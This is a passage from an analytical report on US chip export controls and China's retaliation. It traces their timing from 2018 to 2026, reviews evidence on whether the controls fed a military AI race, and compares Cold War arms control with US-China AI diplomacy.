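| June 2026: Pentagon lists 65 more companies | Measures against 56 US companies | Two weeks | No mention of retaliation |
| Summer 2026: curbs on Chinese drones and other imports | Drone export controls, six US organisations sanctioned | Weeks | Breach of the leaders' consensus |
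| November 2026: remote-access rule | Warnings only, by early December | One day | Breach of the leaders' consensus |

### Slow answers, 2018 to 2023

China could match the first American tariffs on the day they took effect because it imported plenty of American goods. It had no obvious equivalent when Washington cut off ZTE's chips, so Xi asked Trump for help. After Washington added Huawei to its Entity List, China's commerce ministry promised a list of unreliable foreign companies, but it published no rules for the list until September 2020. The first companies it listed, in 2023, were Lockheed Martin and Raytheon, which sell arms to Taiwan.

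The October 2022 controls were far more damaging than either earlier measure, yet CSIS's *China’s New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* describes the first months of China's response as relatively muted. Chinese diplomats criticised the controls and the government complained to the WTO. Officials also reportedly considered more than 1 trillion yuan ($143 billion) in new chip subsidies, but Bloomberg's sources said in January 2023 that the plan was paused.

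CSIS offers two explanations. Big policy responses take time, and much of China's response had been under way since the ZTE ban. A senior American official told CSIS that China's drive to remove American technology from its chip supply chain was "already an eleven" out of ten before October. The second explanation applies more to replacing American technology than to retaliation, but Beijing had been thinking about retaliation too. In April 2020 Xi told a party commission that China should make foreign supply chains more dependent on China to deter others from cutting off its supplies.

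China's responses in 2023 were narrow. Its internet regulator opened a review of Micron in the spring and barred the company's chips from key infrastructure in May. The ban did China little harm, because Micron's customers could buy memory from South Korean or Chinese suppliers instead. In July, China announced export licensing for gallium and germanium, days after the Dutch government published its restrictions on chipmaking tools. Beijing may therefore have been responding to the Dutch restrictions as much as to the American controls of October 2022, in which case the nine months between those controls and the licensing greatly overstate the delay.

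By October 2023, retaliation was coming faster. Three days after the United States widened its chip controls, China announced that it would require licences to export graphite, which battery makers need. Rhodium Group's *All In*, an analysis of the widened controls, already described an "intensifying cycle of retribution".

### From licences to a ban

A licence requirement lets officials slow sales or choose among buyers. In December 2024, one day after the American package, China went further and banned exports of dual-use goods to American military users. The same order banned in principle the export of gallium, germanium and other materials to any American buyer, and tightened checks on graphite.

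Beijing evidently prepared its order in advance. The press had been reporting on the American package for weeks, and China's new regulations on dual-use exports had come into force the day before the package was announced. The Asia Group, a consultancy, expected Beijing to consider further measures against American companies while leaving itself room to respond to the incoming Trump administration (memo, *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes*, 2024).

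The next round was mostly about tariffs. Trump imposed a 10 per cent tariff on Chinese goods on 1 February 2025, and by 4 February China had moved against Google and American makers of farm equipment, according to The Star's *Trump's trade war with China in 2025* (2025). Dunham's *A complete chronology of the 2025 U.S.-China trade tensions* (2025) also lists a 15 per cent Chinese tariff on American coal and liquefied natural gas.

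In April 2025, two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. It also banned exports of dual-use goods to 16 American organisations and barred 11 others from trading with China or investing there (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms*, 2026). China's export controls that year helped pressure Washington into backing down.

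### The affiliates rule and the truce

On 30 September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its affiliates rule, which extends Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. Until then, the restrictions usually did not apply to a subsidiary unless it was listed itself. The rule could therefore cover thousands more Chinese companies at once.

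Nine days later China widened its rare earth controls to more metals, to processing technology and to some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. The control on goods made abroad resembles the US foreign direct product rule, with rare earths in place of American chip tools. The next day Trump announced a further 100 per cent tariff and new export controls. When the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, asked for a phone call, Beijing deferred it, according to a timeline in the Deccan Herald.

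Chinese officials complained that Washington had introduced a string of restrictions, including the affiliates rule, since the trade talks in Madrid in mid-September. The rule probably triggered China's controls, but they were too elaborate to have originated with it. Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues, writing for the Dutch government's China Knowledge Network, attribute them to a system that China had been building for a decade and consolidated in its Export Control Law of 2020. Beijing may also have wanted something to bargain with, since Trump and Xi were due to meet three weeks later.

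Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea. Washington suspended the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November 2025. China suspended the October rare earth controls, the second part of the minerals order and many of its company listings. Reuters' *Timeline of US Trade War with China* (2025) also lists port fees on ships with American links among the suspended measures. China kept its April licensing requirements for rare earths and its ban on dual-use sales to the American military. The affiliates rule is the clearest case in the record of a target's retaliation helping to get a control suspended.

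BIS has never withdrawn the rule. Its latest notice extends the suspension to 10 January 2027, when it will lapse unless Washington acts first. The bureau says it will consider public comments on the rule in a later rulemaking.

The extension came from Trump and Xi's September 2026 meeting in Washington, where they extended the whole truce by two months. Reuters' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) describes a new trade council that will discuss reciprocal tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, and an agreement for China to buy American coal in 2027 and 2028. Beijing thus has more to lose from a breakdown than it did in 2024, when there was no truce.

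### Retaliation inside the truce

The truce has not ended retaliation. On 8 June 2026, less than a month after Trump and Xi met in Beijing, the Pentagon added 65 companies to its list of firms with alleged military links, including Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. Two weeks later, China's finance ministry barred government buyers from dealing with 46 American companies, and the commerce ministry cut off ten from Chinese dual-use goods.

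*Dueling lists*, an analysis by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, considers the procurement ban largely symbolic, because most of the 46 were already under Chinese restrictions and the big arms makers among them sell almost nothing to the Chinese state. The list of ten matters more because it includes MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which Washington is backing so that American industry can do without Chinese rare earths and magnets. Beijing was using a control to slow a rival's development of substitutes, as Washington had tried to do to China's chip industry in December 2024.

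China never called the June measures retaliation, but it openly presented its next package as a response to American restrictions. On 5 August it tightened export controls on drones and their parts, sanctioned six American organisations and opened a security review of imported printers and copiers. The commerce ministry blamed a series of restrictions by the US Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecoms. The Associated Press's *China announces countermeasures against Washington* (2026) reports that China was also responding to the addition of 43 Chinese companies to an American forced-labour list. The ministry called its response "overall restrained", according to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026), and threatened further measures if the restrictions continued.

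In both cases Beijing introduced new measures instead of reviving those it had suspended at Busan. Squire Patton Boggs reads this as measured retaliation within the truce, though it notes that some observers see the truce as only diplomatic cover. It also warns that each measured response makes the next one easier.

### November 2026

The truce faced a harder test on 16 November, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its rule on remote access to chips. Until then, Chinese companies could legally rent time on Nvidia's top chips in Thailand, Malaysia and elsewhere (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*). *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the controls on shipping chips.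 Unusually, it also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release.

Under the rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That is the performance of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, a little over a third of the number of chips DeepSeek used to train V3. Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading customers over several sites that work as one. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence.

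The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because American officials think smugglers are likely to divert chips from these countries to China. Morrison Foerster notes an exemption for buyers with American headquarters and tighter checks on factories that make chips for designers American officials have not approved.

The possible damage is large. *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips.

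Beijing replied the next day. The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from the two leaders' consensus and threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). This wording left Beijing free to decide later what would trigger countermeasures.

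Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen at that year's Asia-Pacific summit. On 24 November, three days before the deadline, China extended its suspension of the minerals ban. Letting the suspension lapse would have been the easiest way to retaliate, because Beijing would not have had to announce anything new. A lapse would have hurt, because China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium. China's early extension, despite its own threat a week earlier, looks like deliberate restraint.

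Analysts and officials have offered several explanations for the extension. The most mundane, from analysts quoted in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), is that Beijing chose the new date of 27 January 2027 because it falls close to the truce's expiry on 10 January. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thinks Beijing had probably planned the extension already, but may have announced it early to send Trump a message after he lobbied for Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia.

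Xi also has domestic reasons to want calm. A party congress in 2027 is expected to give him a fourth term, and purges are still reaching the top of the party. But both were true in August, when Beijing did retaliate, so they can't explain the difference on their own.

Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said Beijing was showing patience while Washington "tries to decide what they want to do", and that its response would depend on the harm to Chinese companies. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce, but "retains a re-escalation switch" if the next chip measure goes further. Waiting to see how strictly officials enforce the rule makes sense because its effect depends heavily on enforcement. Beijing also gives up little by waiting, because all the suspended measures come up for renewal soon.

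| Date | What falls due |
|---|---|
| 10 January 2027 | End of the American suspension of the affiliates rule, of tariff relief, and of China's suspensions of company listings and the October 2025 rare earth controls |
| 19 January 2027 | Close of public comments on the remote-access rule |
| 27 January 2027 | End of China's suspension of the minerals ban |
| Mid-February 2027 | Deadline for existing data centres to get a licence |

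Beijing will have to decide on the first and third of these before it knows how American officials will treat the data centres its companies already use. If it is waiting to see how enforcement goes, another short extension is the most likely outcome in January. An American investigation into Chinese overcapacity might change that, since it could lead to new tariffs. Greer expects to finish it by the end of the year.

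There was no sign of a change in early December, when three American departments warned companies about new Chinese laws. China's commerce ministry replied within a day that the laws were defensive and that American "unilateral bullying" was the real source of risk. Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026) reports no countermeasure.

### Chips, tariffs and Taiwan

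Counting every Chinese countermeasure since 2018 would greatly overstate what the chip controls provoked. China has responded to tariffs within three days, usually with tariffs of its own. It has responded to arms sales to Taiwan by blacklisting the companies involved, most of which do little business in China. The Micron ban and the minerals ban were responses to the chip controls, and the 2023 licensing requirements probably were too. The rare earth licensing requirements of April 2025, which did the most to change Washington's behaviour, were a response to tariffs.

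China's response to the tariffs can't be fully separated from the chip controls, because the chip controls may have helped prompt China to develop the export controls it later used against the tariffs. Qiao-Franco and colleagues think China developed its export controls mainly for deterrence and coercion, in response to what it saw as American abuse of its dependence. If they are right, some of the harm from the April licences traces back to the American measures against ZTE and Huawei. But China had been writing export control rules since the late 1990s, at first to stop the spread of weapons, and its controls also serve its industrial policy. It would probably have had some version of them anyway, and good reason to use them against tariffs as steep as Trump's.

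### What predicts retaliation

The breadth of a control does not predict retaliation well. The October 2022 controls covered an entire country and drew almost no response for months, while the Pentagon's list of June 2026, which had far less immediate effect, drew a response in two weeks. The affiliates rule and the remote-access rule were both broad, but the affiliates rule drew a strong response and the remote-access rule has so far drawn only warnings.

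Surprise doesn't predict retaliation any better. CSIS thinks Chinese leaders expected tougher American controls in 2022 but were surprised by the timing, breadth and sophistication of the October package. The surprise may have slowed their response, since a government can't retaliate quickly with a measure it hasn't prepared. The December 2024 package was expected, and China retaliated faster than it had against any earlier chip controls.

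A coming summit does not reliably prevent retaliation. China widened its rare earth controls three weeks before the Busan summit and announced the August 2026 package seven weeks before the Washington meeting, but held back in November, when the Shenzhen summit was days away. It is a guess based on only three cases, but a measure taken weeks ahead may give negotiators something to trade, while one taken days ahead may spoil the meeting.

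A perceived breach of an understanding looks like a more promising explanation for Chinese retaliation, but it doesn't fit every case. Chinese officials complained of a breach in October 2025 and August 2026, and retaliated both times. They used nearly the same words in November 2026 but didn't retaliate, and in December 2024 they retaliated when there was no understanding to breach.

China's growing ability to retaliate best explains the record. China took seven months to respond to a major package of chip controls in 2022–23, three days in October 2023 and one day in December 2024. Over the same years it acquired the laws, lists and experience it needed to retaliate. Squire Patton Boggs counts well over 150 parties added to China's sanctions list since 2021, and roughly 100 or more on its export control list. Ability doesn't explain everything, though, because China held back in November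 2026, when it was better equipped to retaliate than ever before.

Beijing had more to lose by retaliating in November 2026 than in December 2024. In 2024 the Biden administration had seven weeks left and nothing to offer. In 2026 retaliation would have risked tariff relief, the suspension of the affiliates rule and the goodwill of a president who favours selling China chips. Beijing's means seem to determine how hard it can retaliate, and the value of the relationship seems to determine whether it does. If so, a suspended control would be more useful for preventing retaliation than one already in force, which is close to Clayton and colleagues' account of a power that gets its way through threats. The record fits this reading, but with about a dozen episodes and half a dozen possible causes, it would fit others too.

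### How much the dates prove

Washington acts against China so often that almost any Chinese measure will follow an American one. If American measures came at random, averaging one a month, a Chinese measure on a randomly chosen day would have a 37 per cent chance of falling within two weeks after one, but only a 3 per cent chance of falling within a day. The one-day gap in December 2024 is therefore strong evidence of retaliation, while the two-week gap in June 2026 is weak evidence by itself. The June package also came three weeks after new American guidance on Chinese-owned buyers of AI chips, and could have been a response to that. Squire Patton Boggs' case that it responded to the Pentagon list rests more on who was targeted, since both governments had used a security list against the other's leading commercial technology.

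The reasons Beijing gives for a measure are not much help in judging whether it was retaliation. Citing national security makes the measure easier to defend under trade rules, while calling it retaliation may deter the next control. Officials will choose whichever is more useful, regardless of why they acted.

Some retaliation has no date. Once a licensing system exists, officials can delay approvals without announcing anything, and they can withhold import permits for chips in the same way. A record of announcements therefore misses part of the harm.

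It also tends to miss slow responses, because a measure that comes half a year after a control looks unrelated to it. China's ban on Micron came more than seven months after the October 2022 controls. A response to the remote-access rule with the same delay would come in summer 2027.

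## Official texts, surveys and experiments: do controls feed an arms race?

Governments announce export bans but can expand military AI programmes in secret, so researchers can date China's retaliation more precisely than its arms effort.

A control counts as feeding an arms race if China expands its military AI work, or the compute it gives its armed forces, beyond what it had already planned, and officials cite the control as a reason. Officials' statements to one another are better evidence than their statements to foreigners, whom they may want to deter. A new chip factory does not count by itself, because a state can replace foreign suppliers without buying more weapons.

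Military effort can also rise while total compute falls. Suppose Beijing planned to have 1,000 units of compute and give 50 to the army, and a control cuts the total to 600. If the army still gets 50, civilian users lose all 400 units. If alarmed leaders give it 90, the army has nearly twice what was planned. American officials who could see only the total would think the control was working.

### Containment or narrow security?

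American officials presented the October 2022 controls as a security measure covering a small set of technologies. If Chinese leaders believed that, they could hope to get the controls eased by keeping the technology out of weapons, but they had much less reason for restraint if they thought Washington wanted to hold China back in general.

The data in the largest study of official language end just before those controls. In *Driven to Self-Reliance*, Tan, Dallas and colleagues (2025) collected 482,220 Chinese newspaper articles from 2005 to 2021 with words such as "technology" or "innovation" in their titles, and tracked the monthly use of four terms, including "chokepoint" and "self-reliance". Use of these terms jumped in April 2018, when Washington banned sales to ZTE, and again after it added Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019.

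The party controls these newspapers, so the counts show what leaders wanted to say. Some of the papers are for officials, such as *Study Times*, which the party's elite training school publishes. It called the ZTE ban the biggest alarm for China's industrial and technological security since the country began opening up. Before 2018 only security-focused papers covered the subject much, but afterwards papers of every kind did. Tan and colleagues think the shock helped leaders align a divided bureaucracy. The planning agency and the army had worried about dependence, while the commerce and foreign ministries had favoured openness. This is the best evidence that American controls weakened officials who, like Hu Qili in 2000, wanted to keep buying abroad.

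CSIS found other signs of the same change. In July 2018 the science ministry's newspaper named 35 technologies, seven of them in chips, for which China depended on foreign suppliers. That November Xi said that foreign protectionism was forcing China to become self-reliant, but state news outlets removed the word "self-reliance" from their international editions. The government would have kept the word in if it had only wanted to impress Washington. In September 2020 Xi compared the need for technological independence to China's nuclear weapons programme, though he was talking about industry rather than an arms race.

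The newspaper counts are limited evidence. Once leaders adopt a slogan, hundreds of editors repeat it. A research assistant also picked the terms by reading the *People's Daily*, and a list made with hindsight will favour words that later became fashionable. Alarm about American technology also began before denial. Talk of "network security" jumped after Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance in June 2013, and the army's newspaper was calling for independent innovation that year.

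In November 2025, Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang published the fullest review of Chinese-language writing since October 2022 (*Semiconductors*, 2025). They found a consensus that the technology contest would be long. They also found analysts who saw the controls as a strategy of containment. Li Yan, who works at the think tank of China's Ministry of State Security, called the American approach an "ecosystem war". Researchers at Renmin University described export controls as a tool for suppressing competitors. Zhang Xin, a scholar of digital law, found the narrow security argument weak, because foreign experts believe the Chinese army avoids foreign chips as too risky.

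These readings differ little from earlier ones. An official at the party's training school told a national newspaper in 2019 that Washington meant to curb China's high-tech development. The mood has changed more. After the ZTE ban, the science ministry's newspaper compared relying on foreign technology to begging for alms. By 2025 analysts were writing of "short-term pressure, long-term acceleration", and several thought that China's progress in chips could no longer be reversed and that China would keep to its course even if Washington eased the controls.

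It is much harder to tell what people in Beijing thought in the weeks after October 2022. Chinese diplomats complained, but they would have done so whether or not they accepted the American explanation. Duchâtel and colleagues point out that China hides its doubts from foreigners, so officials who did accept it may never have said so in public.

The containment reading is plausible. Earlier American rules let China advance while staying a few years behind, and officials raised the thresholds as technology improved. As CSIS explains, the Biden administration applied the October 2022 rules to the whole country and intended to keep the thresholds fixed, so that the gap would widen over time.

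### What the Chinese public says

Steinberg and Tan (2022), in *Public responses to foreign protectionism*, ran three online experiments in China with about 3,000 people in each. They told a randomly chosen group that the United States had raised its trade barriers that year, then asked everyone what China should do about its own barriers, on a scale from 0 (raise them a lot) to 10 (lower them a lot).

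| Survey | Average score without the reminder | Effect of the reminder | Share wanting higher barriers, without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | 6.6 | about −0.7 | 13% and 26% |
| July–August 2019 | about 4.3 | −0.7 | 53% and 68% |
| April–May 2021 | 4.5 | −0.9 | 52% and 70% |

The drop of about two points between the first two surveys is much larger than the effect of any reminder. Between those surveys, Trump raised tariffs sharply and Washington put Huawei on the Entity List. The surveys reached different people, but differences in age, education and similar traits do not explain the drop. It is unclear how much of it was a response to the Huawei listing and how much to the tariffs.

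Steinberg and Tan also ran a technology version of the experiment in the first two surveys. People reminded of American limits on high-tech products were much less likely to favour working with foreign firms on technology. In the trade experiments, a wish to hit back at the United States explained only a small part of the effect, and people became less willing to trade with anyone. American controls may therefore make Chinese people warier of Dutch or Japanese companies too.

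*US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China* (Lee, Larsen and Wu, 2025) reports another experiment, which reminded Chinese internet users of either the AI rivalry or American sanctions on Chinese companies. Both reminders made people more willing to share personal data with private companies, especially men and people with degrees. The researchers think nationalism is the likely reason. *Tech Competition, Nationalism, and Data Privacy Perception*, a registered plan that appears to be for the same experiment, set a target of 2,400 respondents. The result matters for AI because developers need data. But people were more willing to share it with companies, not the army, and what they say in a survey may not match what they do.

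The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade with United States* reports a later poll with the most direct question about chip controls. Researchers asked 2,506 Chinese adults between October 2025 and January 2026 how China should respond to continued restrictions on chip exports.

| Preferred response | Share |
|---|---|
| Restrict rare earth exports | 40% |
| Invest more in China's chip industry | 35% |
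| Get round the restrictions through third countries | 21% |
| Negotiate with the United States | 4% |

In the same survey, 62 per cent wanted China to retaliate in a trade war even if doing so hurt the Chinese economy. The controls had already been in place for years, so the survey doesn't show what people would have thought without them. It also didn't offer a military response as a choice.

Other researchers give less weight to foreign pressure. Gueorguiev, in *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion*, defines hawkishness as pessimism about cooperation and finds that it reflects conditions inside China more than pressure from outside, and that survey respondents are less emotional than the Chinese internet suggests. In 2025, after steep American tariffs, most Chinese people still thought free trade was good for them, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese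 Public Broadly Confident in China's Economy*. Reminding people of a grievance can clearly change their next survey answer, but the evidence that it changes their general outlook is weaker.

All of these surveys have limits. Respondents in China may censor themselves, and the state decides much of what they know about the dispute. Steinberg and Tan's respondents were also younger and better educated than the average citizen.

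### From anger to policy

None of these results shows that a control makes people want to fight. The best experiment on that question is about a military clash, and its respondents were American. In *Coercion and Provocation*, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019) recruited 1,761 people online and had them read about a tense dispute between the United States and China over the East China Sea. Each person read one of five versions of what had just happened and was then asked "how far should the US go to assert its claims in this dispute?"

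| What respondents read | Willing to use force |
|---|---|
| No incident | 40% |
| China shot down an American plane, killing the pilot | 64% |
| Chinese and American planes nearly collided | 46% |
| The planes collided, killing the American pilot | 58% |

They define provocation as threats or harm making a target more determined when they ought to make it less so. This definition is narrower than the usual range of costly responses to technology denial, many of which a calm government would also choose.

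The near-miss and the collision differed only by chance, so the collision gave people no new evidence about China's intentions. It still raised support for force by 12 percentage points. In the fifth version the pilot died in a storm, which did not make people more determined. Dafoe and colleagues conclude that people react to harm from an opponent because honour and reputation seem to be at stake. The deliberate attack raised support by 24 points, which suggests that intent adds to the effect, although the scenarios in that comparison also differed in other ways.

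Based on historical cases, they think incidents are more provocative when they look aggressive, public, intentional and disrespectful, and above all when someone dies. A chip control is public and intentional, and Howard Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" was disrespectful, but a chip control doesn't kill anyone. The experiment therefore makes it plausible that controls harden opinion, but it doesn't show by how much. A pilot study in China gave similar results, but it too was about a military incident.

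Public anger matters for policy only if leaders feel bound by it, and Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* describes a debate over whether Chinese public opinion constrains the party or is a tool the party uses. Both views have some merit. In 2018 the Chinese government asked the public how it should respond to Trump's tariffs, and later said that public opinion was on its side. Officials may have listened, or they may have wanted support for a decision they had already made.

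Leaders can also put pressure on themselves by denouncing a foreign provocation. *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (Dafoe, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used Chinese evidence to show that they face more disapproval if they then fail to act tough. But leaders can make concessions easier for the public to accept. Quek and Johnston's 2015 experiment in China tested ways to do this, such as promising economic sanctions instead of force or pointing to the harm conflict would do to China's development. If sanctions satisfy people who might otherwise want force, retaliating with rare earths may relieve some of the pressure for a military response.

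In November 2026 Beijing called the American remote-access rule economic coercion and then held back, so strong words do not always commit it to act. Public anger is an even weaker explanation for a military AI programme, because a secret programme cannot satisfy citizens the way visible tariffs and export bans can. If controls feed an arms race, they probably do so through the fears of a few leaders and officers, whom nobody has surveyed.

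### Budgets, contracts and computers

China's announced defence budget, the easiest indicator to follow, grew by between 6.6 and 8.1 per cent a year from 2018 to 2021, by 7.1 per cent in 2022 and by 7.2 per cent in each of the next three years. Officials set the 2022 figure seven months before the chip controls, and growth did not jump after them. Chinese prices hardly rose in those three years, so the same percentage increase bought a little more. But the budget leaves out some military spending and gives no figure for AI, so leaders could have doubled spending on military AI without any visible change in the total.

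China was interested in military uses of AI before the controls. Its national AI plan of 2017, published nine months before the ZTE ban, called for bringing AI quickly into defence. The Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI* reports that China is building AI into air defence systems and using language models in operations meant to influence how opponents think. Neither fact shows that a control sped up the work.

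The evidence on procurement is the thinnest. The Chinese military publishes some of its contract notices, and analysts can count those that mention AI, but the most sensitive projects are the least likely to appear. A useful count would have to use the same method for the years before and after October 2022. Armies elsewhere also became more interested in AI after ChatGPT appeared that November, so analysts would need to compare any rise in Chinese contracts with the trend in countries that faced no controls.

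National compute programmes are better evidence of earlier plans, although they are mainly civilian. Beijing approved a network of data-centre hubs, known as East Data, West Computing, in February 2022. In 2021 the industry ministry had set a target of 300 exaflops of data-centre computing power by 2025 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). In October 2023, a year after the chip controls, six government departments issued a plan with a target of just over 300 exaflops by the same date. Under the new plan, 35 per cent of the total was also to be suited to AI, but the excitement over ChatGPT would explain that just as well as the controls do.

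Beijing has since made choices that slow its own build-up. In November 2025 it reportedly began requiring state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and ordered those less than 30 per cent complete to remove foreign ones, according to Duchâtel and colleagues. A year later it was leaving about 600,000 Nvidia H200s in Hong Kong. If China's leaders believed the next two years of AI would decide the military balance, they would probably have taken every chip they could get. They seem to care more about not depending on the United States in the 2030s, which makes their response look more like indigenization than arms racing. The army may also have already had the chips it needed.

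In conference slides, Jialu Li reports that industries under American sanctions received more subsidies, more government contracts and faster patent approvals. Some of those industries supply the army, but that is not enough to count this state support as military effort.

On this evidence, there is a good case that controls made Chinese officials more suspicious and more determined to replace American technology, but no good public evidence that they made China spend more on military AI than it would have anyway. Because the missing evidence is mostly secret, its absence is only weak evidence that no increase took place.

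### Denial and the means to race

Supporters of controls can accept that they make Beijing angrier and still favour them, because a determined rival without chips cannot race very fast. According to the reasoning CSIS described in 2023, China's leaders had already decided never to trust the United States on semiconductors by the time Joe Biden took office, so the extra provocation would be small. In this view, Washington could no longer talk them out of pursuing self-reliance and needed to make sure that the effort failed. Allen similarly argues that more determination doesn't bring more capacity.

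The argument is strong for AI in general but weaker for the army. If useful military AI needs only tens of thousands of chips, a small part of Huawei's output would supply them under almost any level of denial, and any extra determination that denial provokes would go into weapons. If it depends on models that take hundreds of thousands of the best chips to train, denial restricts the army as well.

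China may also put its military projects first regardless of controls, as the Soviet Union did. In that case, controls would do little to intensify or slow the arms race.

### Is the lead itself the provocation?

On another view, chip controls matter less to Beijing than the purpose American leaders give for them. In September 2022, three weeks before the controls, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said of advanced chips that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". American politicians and companies have since talked about AI in similar terms. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples, including OpenAI's warning that the Chinese Communist Party is determined to overtake the United States by 2030. Abiri thinks pursuing a lasting lead is a mistake anyway, because the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems fell from nine to two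 per cent in thirteen months.

Theory gives good reason to worry about such statements. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* starts from the premise that a coercer has to convince its target that defiance will bring punishment and that compliance will bring restraint. More power makes the threat easier to believe but the promise harder to believe. A country that says it wants the largest possible lead in a technology with military uses is telling its rival that it will have the means to threaten and less reason to keep its promises. That is how a security dilemma starts, even if the country never intends to use its lead.

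The evidence that rhetoric matters more than the controls is weak. Sullivan's speech and the October controls came too close together to separate their effects by date. Chinese newspapers had already turned to the theme of self-reliance four years before the speech, in the months when Washington acted against ZTE and Huawei.

Steinberg and Tan's second experiment is the closest test of whether the apparent target matters. They told some people that the United States had put tariffs on all its main trading partners, and others that the tariffs fell hardest on China. Support for open trade was 3.64 in the first group and 3.50 in the second, a difference that could be chance. People seem to have reacted to the tariffs themselves, whoever the target was. But tariffs are a familiar kind of commercial dispute, and ordinary citizens may care less about American intentions than generals do. A better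 experiment would describe the same chip control to Chinese officials in two ways, once as a limit on weapons and once as part of a plan to stay far ahead.

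## The diplomatic record: risk cooperation during technology denial

A government that suspects its rival of wanting a permanent lead may still want to avoid an accidental war with it. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their main arms control agreements while CoCom was limiting what Moscow could buy. Washington and Beijing have discussed AI risk several times since the October 2022 chip controls. Technology denial therefore doesn't rule out cooperation on shared dangers, though it may have reduced it. It is hard to estimate how much more cooperation there would have been without the controls, because there are so few agreements to compare.

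The agreements also differ in how much they require of each government. A joint statement requires almost nothing. An emergency channel requires a little more, and helps only if officials at the other end answer. Limits on weapons or AI systems require much more, and each side needs a way to check that the other is keeping them. Washington and Moscow eventually agreed on limits with inspections, while Washington and Beijing have so far agreed only on statements, talks and a channel.

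### Arms control while CoCom was in force

| Date | Agreement | Western controls at the time |
|---|---|---|
| June 1963 | Hotline between Washington and Moscow | Narrowed list, reasonably well enforced |
| August 1963 | Ban on nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Narrowed list, reasonably well enforced |
| May 1972 | SALT I: limits on missile defences and a freeze on long-range missile launchers | Loosening |
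| June 1973 | Joint research on nuclear energy | Loose, with many exceptions |
| December 1987 | INF Treaty, eliminating ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Strict |
| April 1988 | Exchanges on reactor safety, two years after the Chernobyl accident | Strict, though Congress cut back American controls that year |

The 1963 test ban left out underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. American negotiators wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and Soviet leaders would accept only two or three. The treaty covered only tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. In 1972 each side promised not to interfere with the satellites the other used to count its missiles. Moscow first accepted regular inspections of its missile sites in 1987, and American inspectors were then stationed outside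 a missile plant at Votkinsk.

None of this depended on trade in technology. Each superpower built its own missiles and had its own means of counting the other's, so Moscow could accept limits without first getting computers or machine tools from the West. By 1972 it also had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States, so a freeze did not leave it permanently behind.

China's position on AI is much weaker. The chips Washington denies China are among the things an AI agreement would most likely limit or monitor, and China has far fewer of them than the United States. Beijing has consistently rejected three-way talks on reducing nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). It could make the same argument about compute.

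The early 1970s produced more agreements than the years just before or after, while Western controls were loosening. Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger treated trade as a reward for Soviet restraint. In *Safeguarding Détente* (2022), the historian Mario Daniels studies American exports of powerful computers in that decade as a diplomatic tool. Washington could also withhold sales. In July 1978, after a Soviet court convicted the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky, Jimmy Carter blocked the sale of an American computer to the Soviet news agency TASS.

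The conditions on sales of large computers, such as usage reports and Western staff on site, also let the West watch how Soviet buyers used particular machines. This is probably the closest Cold War precedent for monitoring a rival's compute, and it was possible only because the West had sold the machines.

Much of this broke down after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979. Within weeks Carter halted high-technology exports and asked the Senate to put off its vote on SALT II, a treaty on long-range weapons that he had signed in June. After Poland's government declared martial law, Ronald Reagan declined to renew agreements on science, energy and space. Soviet negotiators walked out of the missile talks in November 1983, when new American missiles began arriving in Western Europe.

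Controls tightened and talks broke down in the same years, but the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, martial law in Poland and the missile deployments in Europe explain both. Some cooperation continued. Both governments largely kept within the SALT II limits until 1986, although the Senate never approved the treaty, and in 1984 they agreed to add fax machines to the hotline. The INF Treaty is the strongest counterexample to the view that denial prevents agreement, because Reagan signed it in 1987, the year the Toshiba sale became a scandal in Washington.

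### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

| Date | Event | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Joe Biden and Xi agree to resume climate talks | Five weeks after the first big chip controls |
| November 2023 | Both countries sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety | Two weeks after wider chip controls |
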